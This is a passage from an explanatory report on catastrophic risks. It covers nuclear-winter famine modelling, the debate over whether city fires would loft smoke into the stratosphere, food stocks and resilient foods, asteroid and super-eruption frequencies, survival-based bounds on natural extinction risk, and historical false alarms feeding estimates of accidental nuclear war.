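The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is a war between Russia and an alliance led by the United States. The percentages are shares of the 6.7 billion people who lived in the studied countries in 2010, the year of the food data. In the largest war, famine kills about fifteen times as many people as the explosions do, and most of the famine victims live in countries that were not attacked.

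These totals depend heavily on what people do. The team assumed that:

- countries stop all international trade in food;
- people eat everything in store during the first year;
- half of the grain that now goes to animals goes to people instead, and the other half still feeds animals;
- each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 calories a day and gives the rest nothing.

The last assumption is brutal, but it lowers the estimated number of deaths, because if a starving country shared its food equally, everyone might get too little to live on.

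The ban on trade matters most. Governments do restrict exports when harvests fail, as Russia did with wheat after the drought of 2010, so this assumption may not be too pessimistic. When the team instead assumed that the world shared its food equally, gave all livestock grain to people and wasted nothing at home, there was enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The 2.5 billion deaths in that scenario would therefore come from how people divided the food. With 150 million tonnes, there wouldn't be enough food however people divided it.

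Food losses would also vary by country. With 150 million tonnes of soot and livestock still eating their usual share of the crops, the food available in the second year falls by about 99 percent in the United States, Russia and China, and by 67 percent in India. Australia is the main exception. Without trade, about half of its calories would come from wheat, which in the model grows only slightly worse, or even better, in the cold. New Zealand is also affected fairly little. The team warn that both countries would probably receive many refugees.

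The crop model leaves out killing frosts, the loss of pollinating insects, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, all of which would make the food shortage worse. It also leaves out farmers switching to hardier crops or moving to warmer land, which would help. The team didn't subtract people who had already died from the number who needed feeding, which makes the shortage look somewhat larger.

The headline figure of "more than 2 billion" for India and Pakistan also assumes a larger war than readers might expect, with at least 250 weapons of 100 kilotons each. Recent estimates give the two countries about 350 warheads between them, and most of those are probably well below 100 kilotons. The scenario with weapons as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and 5 million tonnes of soot leaves 255 million people without food, which would still be one of the worst disasters in history.

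### Would the smoke rise that far?

All of these estimates assume the soot is already high in the atmosphere. Researchers disagree most about whether burning cities would put it there.

Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US weapons laboratory, tried to model the fire itself in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). They used the familiar scenario of 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs exploding over India and Pakistan. When they put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper troposphere of their climate model, they got much the same cooling as earlier researchers. But their simulated fires produced only about 3.7 million tonnes, and most of it stayed below about 12 km, where rain could still remove it. The remaining effects on temperature were small and lasted no more than five years, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

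The two groups largely agree about what soot would do once it was high enough. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), a comparison published by a research centre at Nagasaki University, attributes their disagreement to how much soot the fires would produce and what kind of fires they would be. In a firestorm, many fires merge and draw in air from all sides, which makes them burn harder and sends the smoke up in a single column. Hiroshima, Hamburg and Dresden had firestorms during the Second World War. An ordinary fire moves along a front, and its smoke doesn't rise nearly as high.

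Robock's group objected that Los Alamos had simulated a fire in a suburb of Atlanta, which has far less to burn than a crowded city centre. The group also objected that the simulation assumed dry air and too much wind for a firestorm to form, and that it covered only 40 minutes.

The Los Alamos team answered in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019). They ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel, and pointed out that the wind at ground level was 2.4 metres per second, slow enough for a firestorm. They defended the short run by arguing that most of the soot able to rise far does so early. They also said they had deliberately overestimated the soot by assuming that all the fuel became soot. They accepted that their fire hadn't become a firestorm, but thought one was unlikely anyway in Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. Robock replies that the contents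 of a concrete building burn even if its walls don't.

In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, Wagman and colleagues (2020) simulated fires with different amounts of fuel and found that the effect on climate depended on how much burned. With 10 kg of burned material per square metre, rain soon removed the soot and the world's average climate hardly changed. With 160 kg per square metre and 100 simultaneous fires like the great urban firestorms of the past, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier studies.

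The objection about dry air has held up better than Los Alamos expected. Atmospheric scientists at Berkeley worked through the problem in 2022, and the basic calculation is short. Rising dry air cools by about 10 °C per kilometre, while the air around it is cooler by only about 6 °C for each kilometre of height. A hot plume therefore loses 4 °C of its advantage with every kilometre it climbs, and stops when it has none left:

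height gained (km) = extra temperature (°C) ÷ (10 − 6).

A dry smoke plume rises 250 metres for each degree Celsius that it starts above the temperature of its surroundings. To climb from 1 km to the stratosphere at 15 km in the tropics, it has to start almost 60 °C hotter than the surrounding air. If it mixes with cool air on the way, it has to start hotter still, by about 300 °C for a fire with a radius of 1 km. The dry plumes in the Berkeley simulations had less than half the heat they needed. When the scientists added moisture to the same atmosphere that Los Alamos had used, water vapour condensed in the rising smoke and released enough heat to carry it into the stratosphere.

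That seriously weakens the Los Alamos result as evidence about firestorms. It doesn't show whether a firestorm would start in a modern concrete city, or how much soot the rain from the same moisture would wash out.

The Los Alamos simulations also covered only the small war. A war with thousands of larger weapons would burn many more cities, probably including some that burn easily, so finding no nuclear winter after 100 small bombs is weak evidence about a war between the United States and Russia. The 150-million-tonne figure for that war is also uncertain. It is based on 4,400 weapons, while the largest of the four scenarios that the National Academies committee proposed for future research has 2,000. The committee assumed that a country would use about half its weapons and keep the rest to deter others.

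That committee had access to classified information about how modellers estimate smoke, but it ran no models of its own and didn't estimate how bad any particular war would be. It judged that scientists understand the climate fairly well, but understand the fires, the ecosystems and people's reactions much less well. Researchers know far less about what would burn in a city than about what burns in a forest. They don't know how well rubble burns, or whether blast waves would put out more fires than they start. Organic material in the smoke may also help it attract water and fall out sooner, which adds to the uncertainty.

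The committee recommended that several teams run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists already do for global warming. The 2022 food study needs this kind of check because it used one climate model and ran every scenario except the smallest only once. At the launch, the National Academies also asked researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases, Exchange Monitor reported in *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* (2025). That makes sense for military planning, but the extreme cases are the ones that matter for extinction risk, and researchers would do better to estimate how likely they are than to stop studying them.

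The 2-billion and 5-billion figures are best read as estimates of what would happen if the assumed amount of soot reached the stratosphere, not as forecasts of what a war would do.

### How long would stored food last?

The FAO recently estimated that the world harvests about 3 billion tonnes of cereals a year and has around 900 million tonnes in store when the next harvest begins. Those stocks would last between three and four months at the normal rate of use. They would last much longer if they all went to people, because animals and industry use more than half of the world's cereals.

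Suppose everyone lived on grain alone and got the 1,911 calories a day from the 2022 study. A kilogram of grain has about 3,500 calories, so each person would need roughly 200 kg a year, and 8.3 billion people would need about 1.65 billion tonnes. The time that stocks can fill the gap is

T = S ÷ (N − (1 − f) × H).

Here T is the time in years, S is the grain in store, N is the amount people use in a year, f is the fraction of the harvest lost, and H is the normal harvest. If the remaining harvest is larger than N, there is no shortfall.

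| Harvest lost each year | Stocks last, at normal use | Stocks last, on survival rations |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Just over 4 years | No gap |
| 50% | 7 months | 6 years |
| 90% | 4 months | 8 months |

Rationing makes a large difference in the middle row. A world that lost half its harvests could feed everyone for six years if people stopped feeding grain to animals and shared the available food. The margin is small, though, and if the loss were 60 percent, the stocks would last only two years.

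If 90 percent of the harvest were lost, rationing would make food last about four months longer. After that, the remaining harvest of 300 million tonnes would feed about 1.5 billion people. The Rutgers-led team used a much more detailed method and reached a similar figure, 1.4 billion, for the worst war it modeled.

The calculation is crude. It underestimates the food available because it leaves out potatoes, vegetables, meat and fish, and cereals supply only about half of the calories people now eat. It also assumes, too optimistically, that nobody hoards and that the grain can reach the people who need it. China holds about half of the world's stocks, and many poor countries that import their food hold very little. Stocks would be far larger if the disaster came just after the northern harvest than if it came just before.

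### Food without sunlight

The engineers David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce argued in a 2014 book that humanity could feed everyone for about five years even if sunlight almost disappeared. Their argument relies on the world's huge stores of material that people can't eat but can turn into food. Mushrooms grow on wood, some bacteria live on natural gas, and enzymes can turn plant fibre into sugar. Cattle and some insects can eat leaves and straw.

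Most of the war scenarios are less extreme than that, because they only dim the Sun. Farmers could then move hardy crops such as potatoes towards the equator, build simple greenhouses, and grow seaweed. Jehn and colleagues have since modelled seaweed farming in a nuclear winter and found that seaweed would still grow in tropical seas. In their model, farms could produce the equivalent of about 45 percent of the world's food needs within 9 to 14 months, counting food, animal feed and fuel together. Seaweed grew better after more severe wars, because colder surface water mixes with the deeper water and brings up nutrients. The main limit was how quickly people could build the farms.

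The Rutgers-led team left these foods out of its estimates. It called them potentially lifesaving but doubted that people could make all the necessary changes in time for the second year.

Time seems to be the biggest problem. In the worst row of the food budget, perfectly rationed stocks run out after 8 months, before the first large seaweed farms would be ready even on the faster schedule. The delay before the worst harvests would help, but nobody would ration perfectly.

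Protein factories are harder to scale up than seaweed farms. Companies already make protein from bacteria that eat natural gas, mostly for fish feed, and one of the largest plants, in Chongqing, China, has a planned capacity of 20,000 tonnes a year. A 90 percent loss of the harvest would leave a gap of about 1.35 billion tonnes of grain, more than 60,000 times as much. Bacterial protein would only need to supply a small part of the diet, and engineers would work much faster in an emergency, but they would be starting with almost no capacity.

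Most of these plans also depend on trade. The best places to grow food would be near the equator, but much of the machinery and many of the engineers are further north. Seaweed farms need rope, boats and fuel, and a country has little reason to send these abroad unless it expects food in return. Governments, some of which had just been at war, would have to make such agreements within weeks, while their citizens were hoarding food. The National Academies committee considers human behaviour one of the hardest parts of the problem to predict. Models that assume orderly cooperation seem best suited to showing what is physically possible.

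People's ability to cope would depend partly on what caused the darkness. After a large eruption, or an asteroid that fell far from the main industrial regions, most factories, ports and governments would still be working, and nobody would have a recent enemy to distrust. A nuclear war could block as much sunlight and also destroy many of the paper mills, chemical plants and gas pipelines that people would need to make food without it.

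Resilient foods could still prevent many deaths even if they couldn't feed everyone. Replacing only a tenth of the 1.65 billion tonnes of grain that everyone would need to survive would feed about 800 million people. A single plant like the one in Chongqing could produce enough food to keep a few thousand people alive.

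## How often do asteroids and volcanoes block the Sun, and what does our survival so far prove?

Asteroids wider than 1 km hit the Earth about once every 640,000 years, and volcanic eruptions roughly ten times the size of Tambora's happen about once every 17,000 years. Humans and their ancestors have therefore survived many large eruptions and probably a few large impacts. From this we can estimate an upper limit on the chance that nature will wipe us out, but that limit depends on assumptions that are easy to miss.

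| Event | Average time between events |
|---|---|
| Asteroid over 10 m | 2 to 40 years |
| Asteroid over 140 m | About 20,000 years |
| Asteroid over 1 km | About 640,000 years |
| Asteroid over 5 km | About 33 million years |
| Magnitude 7 eruption, such as Tambora | 1,200 years (680 to 2,100) |
| Magnitude 8 eruption, or "super-eruption" | 17,000 years (5,200 to 48,000) |
| Eruption as large as Toba's | 60,000 to 6 million years |
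| Flood basalt (lava flows lasting hundreds of thousands of years) | 20 to 30 million years |

### Counting asteroids

Telescopes miss many of the asteroids that come near the Earth, so astronomers can't just count the ones they see. Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues (2024), in *NEOMOD 3*, corrected for this using data from the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona, which detected more than 15,000 near-Earth objects between 2013 and 2022. They simulated asteroids on many orbits and calculated what fraction the survey would have detected. If the survey would detect only half of some kind of asteroid, there must be about twice as many of that kind as it found.

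A small pale asteroid can also look as bright as a large dark one. To convert brightness to size, the team used a space telescope's observations of 428 objects in infrared light, which comes from an asteroid's own heat. They estimated that about 830 near-Earth objects are wider than 1 km, give or take 60, and about 20,000 are wider than 140 m.

Each of the 830 asteroids has roughly a 2 in a billion chance of hitting the Earth in a given year. For all 830 combined, that works out to about one impact every 600,000 years, and the team's more careful calculation gives one every 640,000.

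Craters on the Moon provide a check, because no wind or water has worn them away. A 1-km asteroid makes a crater about 20 km wide there. Nesvorný and colleagues calculated how many craters their estimated asteroid population should make, and got a number between two standard estimates from crater counts. The check is weak for large craters, because most of them are on old ground that a different population of asteroids may have hit.

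Estimates for smaller asteroids vary more. *NEOMOD 2* (2023) gives a 4.5 percent chance that one wider than 140 metres will hit the Earth this millennium, or about one impact every 22,000 years. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) gives one impact every 11,000 years, but that figure comes from only three simulated impacts. For 10-metre objects, *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025) reports estimates that differ by a factor of ten.

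Even a 1-km asteroid might not block the Sun for long. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites an older estimate that impacts big enough to seriously disrupt photosynthesis happen only about once every 15 million years.

### Crossing asteroids off a list

Astronomers can estimate the asteroid risk for the next hundred years much more accurately than by using these averages. An asteroid follows a predictable orbit, so once they have found one, they can calculate whether it will hit the Earth this century. None of the asteroids found so far has a meaningful chance of doing so.

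By the count that the philosopher Toby Ord used in 2020, astronomers had already found 95 percent of the asteroids wider than 1 km. He put the chance of an impact by one of that size in the next century at about 1 in 120,000. A rough calculation gives almost the same answer:

chance per century = share not yet found × (100 ÷ 640,000).

If no asteroids had been found, the chance would be 1 in 6,400. With only 5 percent left to find, it is 1 in 128,000. *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* (2026) puts the share found lower, at 88 percent, which would raise the chance to about 1 in 53,000, more than double but still very small.

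This assumes the undiscovered asteroids move much like the known ones. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* argues that they probably do, because every survey so far would have had to miss any large population on very different orbits. The Rubin Observatory in Chile should soon test this. *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) forecasts that the observatory's ten-year survey will find about 127,000 near-Earth objects, including 91 percent of those wider than 1 km.

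The main gap in the *NEOMOD 3* count is comets that spend most of their time in the outer solar system. Nobody can rule out a collision with one of these comets before it comes close enough to see.

### Reading old eruptions

Volcanologists have to work from what past eruptions left behind. Their magnitude scale rises by one for each tenfold increase in erupted material. A magnitude 7 eruption produces 100 billion tonnes, and a magnitude 8 produces a trillion.

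Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018), in *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, used a database of 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years. Erosion or later deposits are more likely to have hidden the evidence of older eruptions, so counting every entry equally would wrongly suggest that eruptions used to be much rarer. The team therefore used only the periods for which the record looked complete, mostly the last 2,000 years, and went back 100,000 years only for the largest eruptions. They then fitted a smooth curve to the results.

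The curve gives a magnitude 8 eruption every 17,000 years. An earlier study put the interval between 45,000 and 714,000 years, but it used eruptions from the past 36 million years without correcting for all the missing ones. But the newer estimate depends on very few large eruptions. The database has only four between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5, and the team suspect that about eight more remain unidentified.

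Ice cores offer a separate record. Sulphate from a large eruption falls on Greenland and Antarctica and leaves a layer in the ice that scientists can date, even when they can't identify the volcano. But the amount of sulphate in the layer is only a rough guide to the size of the eruption.

The largest eruption of the past 100,000 years was Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago, at magnitude 9.1. Estimates for eruptions of that size range from one every 60,000 years to one every 6 million years. The estimates vary so much because there are so few such eruptions to count. One eruption in 100,000 years is statistically compatible with an average interval anywhere from about 18,000 to 4 million years.

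When a volcano erupts depends on how much molten rock has collected underground, how much of it can escape at once and when the rock above gives way. Geologists can't measure these well enough to rule out an eruption over the next century. Even a huge reservoir may be harmless. The largest known one, under the Andes, may hold more than 100,000 cubic kilometres of molten rock, but Rougier and colleagues note that most of the surrounding material is crystal, so a single eruption couldn't release it all.

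The long-run average is therefore still the best guide to the next hundred years. It puts the chance of a super-eruption at about 0.6 percent, about 700 times Ord's figure for a 1-km asteroid.

### Did Toba nearly kill everyone?

Some researchers used to think the Toba eruption nearly caused human extinction, because the human population seemed to have shrunk sharply at about the same time. Robock's group, which also simulated nuclear winter, estimated that it cooled the world by 8 to 17 °C.

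More recent evidence suggests the eruption's effects were milder. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, cites a newer simulation in which inhabited parts of Africa cooled by less than 4 °C, and archaeological evidence that early humans in India survived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues add that communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption.

None of this rules out a short disaster. Some of the African climate records average conditions over decades, so they could miss the effects of sulphate, which falls out of the stratosphere within a few years. People could have gone through several terrible years and recovered without leaving much trace. If the population did nearly disappear, it recovered well enough that archaeologists are struggling to find evidence of the decline.

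### A limit from two million years of survival

Toba was a single eruption, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the length of time humans have survived to estimate an upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural causes combined, including any that nobody has thought of.

Suppose the chance of extinction from natural causes is the same every year, and call it r. The chance of surviving one year is 1 − r. The chance of surviving T years is that number multiplied by itself T times, which for small r is very close to

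P(surviving T years) = e^(−rT),

where e is about 2.718. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If r were 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million. A risk that high is very hard to reconcile with our being here.

Turning the formula round gives the yearly risk at which survival would have had some chosen probability L:

r = ln(1/L) ÷ T.

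If L is 1 in 10, then ln(1/L) is about 2.3, and dividing by 200,000 gives a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000. At any higher risk, our ancestors would have had less than a 1 in 10 chance of surviving this long. A stricter test sets L at one in a million, so it rules out only risks that would have given them less than a one in a million chance.

| Start of the record | Years | Limit on yearly risk, L = 1 in 10 | Limit on yearly risk, L = 1 in a million |
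|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens* fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The best-known result, a risk below 1 in 870,000 a year, combines the longest record with the less strict test. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say the risk is likely below that limit and almost guaranteed to be below 1 in 14,000 a year. Over a century, the first limit is about 1 in 8,700 and the second is about 1 in 140.

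Using the whole genus also changes what counts as survival, because *Homo* has survived even though most of its species died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that a typical human species or close relative lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after allowing for gaps in the fossil record. The shorter lifetime corresponds to a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 900,000, just below the limit of 1 in 870,000. The highest extinction rate they cite for mammals is 1 in 560,000 per year, which is above the limit, although other estimates for mammals are much lower. It seems safer to treat the limit as a rough guide than as a firm ceiling.

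The same method works for a single hazard. If a super-eruption happens every 17,000 years, our genus has lived through nearly 120 of them. If each had carried a 2 percent chance of killing everyone, the chance of surviving them all would have been less than 1 in 10, so the risk per eruption was probably below 2 percent.

Our survival proves much less about asteroids. In two million years, only about three asteroids wider than 1 km would have hit Earth, and probably none wider than 5 km. The largest asteroids are less worrying because they are rare, not because we have survived them.

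### Were our ancestors just lucky?

Only members of a surviving species can ask how long their species has survived. If a thousand planets had people like us and natural disasters killed off all but one population, the scientists on the last planet would still find that their own species had survived every disaster so far. They might conclude that their universe was safe when they had been lucky.

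This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom argued in 2005 that our existence alone can't rule out even a universe where a typical region loses all its life every 10,000 years. Researchers call the resulting blind spot the "anthropic shadow".

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much this could distort their limit. They assumed that a species must reach some further stage, such as language or science, before it can study its own past, and calculated the chance of a long record of survival given that the species had reached that stage.

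In their simplest model, science arrives by chance and is equally likely to arrive in any year. If it is extremely unlikely in any given year, the chance of seeing a record of at least T years changes from e^(−rT) to

(1 + rT) × e^(−rT).

For 200,000 years and L = 1 in 10, this weakens the limit from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000. With the stricter test, the limit weakens only slightly, from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

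The effect is small because species in a dangerous world have little time to develop science. Suppose species usually last only 1,000 years, while science normally takes a million. A few lucky species will still develop science, but nearly all of those will do it early, before something kills them. Their scientists would find that their species was about 1,000 years old. Ours is about 200,000 years old, which is much more likely if the world is safer than that.

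This reasoning fails if science can't develop early. If it always took exactly 200,000 years, every scientist would find that their species had survived at least that long, whatever the risk, so its survival would be no evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also tried models where science requires many separate steps or becomes more likely over time, and found that survival can provide little evidence in these models too.

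They think such rigid timing is implausible. Some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. If the timing varied that much between places, it could presumably have varied for the species as a whole. That is reasonable, though making art early is very different from doing science early. Baum mentions that the mild climate of the past 10,000 years may have been crucial for civilisation. If so, people might have had to wait for it, although they could have used an earlier warm period about 130,000 years ago.

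Turchin objects that nobody was able to make the relevant observations until about 50 years ago. But the argument by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues only requires that someone could have made them earlier, even if nobody did.

Other evidence avoids the problem because our existence doesn't depend on what it shows. Most great apes show no sign of a population crash around the time of the Toba eruption, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans. Surveys also count the asteroids that are now in orbit and haven't hit us. If large impacts were far more common than the Earth's history suggests, these surveys should be finding many more asteroids.

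Turchin thinks that even with the shadow, humanity would have at least millions of years before a natural catastrophe. He worries mainly that a system such as the climate could be much closer to a tipping point than its past suggests, so people might accidentally push it past that point. He excludes asteroids from this worry because almost nothing people do makes a large impact more likely.

### Are we as hard to kill as our ancestors?

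The formula assumes that r has stayed the same or fallen. Baum accepts that the hazards have probably changed little in 200,000 years, but he argues the people exposed to them have changed enormously.

Small bands of hunter-gatherers could have lived through impacts and eruptions that would wreck a society dependent on electricity, shipping and large harvests. A disaster that would destroy today's global economy might have left no trace in their archaeology. In 2010, Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland erupted about one 20,000th as much material as Toba had, and it still stopped air travel across northern Europe.

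Modern weapons add another way for asteroids to cause a disaster. Baum has documented seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an asteroid or meteor explosion caused some kind of military reaction. An explosion that would have done little harm 50,000 years ago could now start a war if a government mistook it for a nuclear attack.

Baum is mostly concerned with the collapse of civilisation. Civilisation of any kind has a much shorter record, only about 10,000 years, and a global industrial economy is far younger still. With 10,000 years and L at 1 in 10, the formula limits the risk of losing civilisation everywhere to about 1 in 4,300 a year.

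Baum's argument is weaker for extinction. The older limit would fail only if modern people were worse than their ancestors at keeping even a few survivors alive. He imagines a future where this could happen because survival depends on subsistence farming and nobody still knows how to do it. But he allows that some of the risks may have fallen because there are now far more people, in far more places.

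So the limit still applies to anything that would kill everyone however they lived. It also shows how much more dangerous modern conditions would have to make a natural hazard for it to become a serious extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider the claim that a natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. For that to be true, modern life must have made such diseases at least 14 times as dangerous as the most cautious limit allows, and 870 times as dangerous as the least cautious figure in their abstract suggests. Most of the risk would then come from how people live, even though the disease was natural.

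The limit doesn't apply to new technologies, because our ancestors never faced them. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. With L at 1 in 10, surviving that long rules out only a yearly extinction risk above about 1 in 35, and almost nobody would have thought the risk was that high. For an AI system capable of killing everyone, we have no survival record to put into the formula.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suspect that the risks people have created are larger than the natural ones, but they admit this is much more speculative. They give the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy guessed that the odds of nuclear war were between one in three and even. If his guess was right, and we suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their strictest limit on the risk from all natural causes combined.

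## How likely is a nuclear war that starts by accident?

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates a 0.02 to 7 percent chance each year that the United States or Russia will launch nuclear missiles because of a false alarm. The range is so wide because warning systems have produced many false alarms, but no leader has ever launched missiles in response to one. Researchers therefore have some data on how often false alarms occur, but almost none on how likely one is to lead to a launch.

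### Minutes to decide

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors indicate an incoming attack but before the warheads land. Countries prepare to do this because a first strike might destroy their land-based missiles or cut off the leaders who could order a reply. A leader who waits for the first explosion will know the attack is real, but may have much less left to respond with.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described how the American system worked. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later. Because the two measure different things, something that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other.

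If the data look threatening, duty officers hold a "missile display conference" to check them. If they can't rule out an attack, a "threat assessment conference" brings in senior commanders. The last stage is a "missile attack conference" with the president, who decides whether to launch. In 1979 the officers held 78 display conferences about possible threats to North America. Hart and Goldwater counted only four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, and two of those were about real objects, a falling rocket body and a Soviet training launch. The United States had never held a missile attack conference.

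A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, but detecting and checking it takes much of that time. Barrett and colleagues used figures from a 1986 study for how long leaders would have left to decide how to respond.

| Country warned, and type of missile | Minutes left after both kinds of sensor agree | Minutes left after one kind detects an attack |
|---|---|---|
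| United States, land-based missile | 15 | 20 |
| Russia, land-based missile | 11 | 16 |
| United States, missile from a nearby submarine | 0 | 3 |
| Russia, missile from a nearby submarine | 0 | 0 |

These are the most likely values, and the study gives wide ranges around them. Waiting for the second kind of sensor would catch many false alarms, but it takes about five minutes, and an attack from a nearby submarine may leave no time to wait.

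### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet strike that included more than 200 submarine missiles. A test scenario had got into the live warning display. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), nobody could explain how the test software got there, and NORAD couldn't reproduce the failure, though many accounts blame someone for loading the wrong tape.

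The best evidence is a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, in *NORAD False Alarm*, by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979). Within a minute of the alarm, officers at other command posts noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Senior commanders concluded in less than six minutes that there was no attack. By then fighter aircraft had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without him. Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had done so. Brown had a motive to reassure the president, but he had far better access to the facts than Kimball.

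The second alarm came at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. The number soon jumped to 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines.

This time the cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the line was open. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s. Officers soon suspected an error because the sensors showed no missiles and different command posts were getting different numbers, but the alert still lasted about half an hour. Three days later, bomber crews started their engines again while NORAD was running the system to find the fault.

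Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to launching a nuclear war in June 1980. But the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". Both conclusions could be right, since a crisis can begin long before anyone considers a launch. Brown's tone had also changed by the time of the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), in which he told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

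Robert Gates, later the head of the CIA, recounted that a military assistant woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to wake the president with a call, he heard that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this incident to November 1979 and Kimball to June 1980. June seems more likely, because that month's alarm began in the middle of the night and filled screens with 2s and 0s.

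The evidence for the two alarms in Moscow is thinner. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites showed several American Minuteman missiles heading for the Soviet Union (UPI, 2019). The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for the heat of missile engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because, in his words, "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles." Ground radars later detected no missiles.

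The mistake came at a dangerous time. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and an American intelligence review quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger" that year. Petrov's job was only to assess the warning and report it, although people often describe him as having had his finger on the button. Barrett and colleagues class the alarm as roughly equal to an American threat assessment conference, one stage below the leaders.

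On 25 January 1995, Norway launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights, and on Russian radars it looked like a missile from an American submarine. Norway had warned Russia in advance, but the message hadn't reached the radar crews. According to Global Issues' *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), President Boris Yeltsin reported that he had activated his mobile nuclear command system. Radar operators followed the rocket for several minutes and saw that it wasn't heading for Russia. Barrett and colleagues know of no other case in which an alarm led an American or Russian leader to explicitly consider an immediate nuclear response. Relations between the two countries were fairly good at the time, which presumably made the alarm easier to doubt.

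### From alarms to a yearly risk

Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out which combinations of failures would cause an accident. In simplified form, the yearly rate of mistaken launches is

launches per year = A × S × L.

A is the number of serious false alarms a year, S is the chance that officers mistake one for an attack and report it to their leader, and L is the chance that the leader then launches. The model treats calm periods and crises separately and adds the results.

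| Input | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Serious false alarms in each country | Either 0 or 2 a year, averaging 0.86 | American records, 1977 to 1983 |
| Chance of a US-Russian crisis starting in a year | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | Mostly the Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban Missile Crisis |
| Chance that a leader launches in a calm period | Average of 1 in 3 | The 1995 rocket |
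| Chance that a leader launches in a crisis | Anywhere from 0 to 100% | None |

The model estimates S from the number of serious alarms that have not reached the leaders. If something hasn't happened in n trials, a standard estimate of the probability that it will happen in the next one is 1 ÷ (n + 2). With the average inputs, the two countries would have had about 63 serious alarms over the 37 years the model covers, so S would be about 1 in 65. Multiplying 1.7 alarms a year by 1/65 and by 1/3 gives a risk of about 0.9 percent a year in calm periods.

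Across 10,000 combinations of inputs, the full model gives an average risk of accidental nuclear war of 2 percent a year and a median of 0.9 percent. About half of the average risk comes from calm periods. If leaders would never believe an alarm in a calm period, the average falls to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

The weakest input is the 1 in 3 chance of launching in a calm period. It comes from applying the statistical method to one case with no launch, not from anything known about how leaders think. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the estimated risk from calm periods is about 30 times too high. On the other hand, the method for S assumes that no alarm has ever reached a leader, although Barrett and colleagues treat the 1995 rocket as one that did. Including it in the calculation of S as well would roughly double S.

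Barrett and colleagues put more weight on the ranges and trends than on any single number. Their alarm data were 30 years old when they wrote, because NORAD had stopped publishing such figures in the mid-1980s. They also assumed that the Russian system works much like the American one. They checked their result against the absence of any nuclear war in 37 years, but that record rules out only risks above about 8 percent a year.

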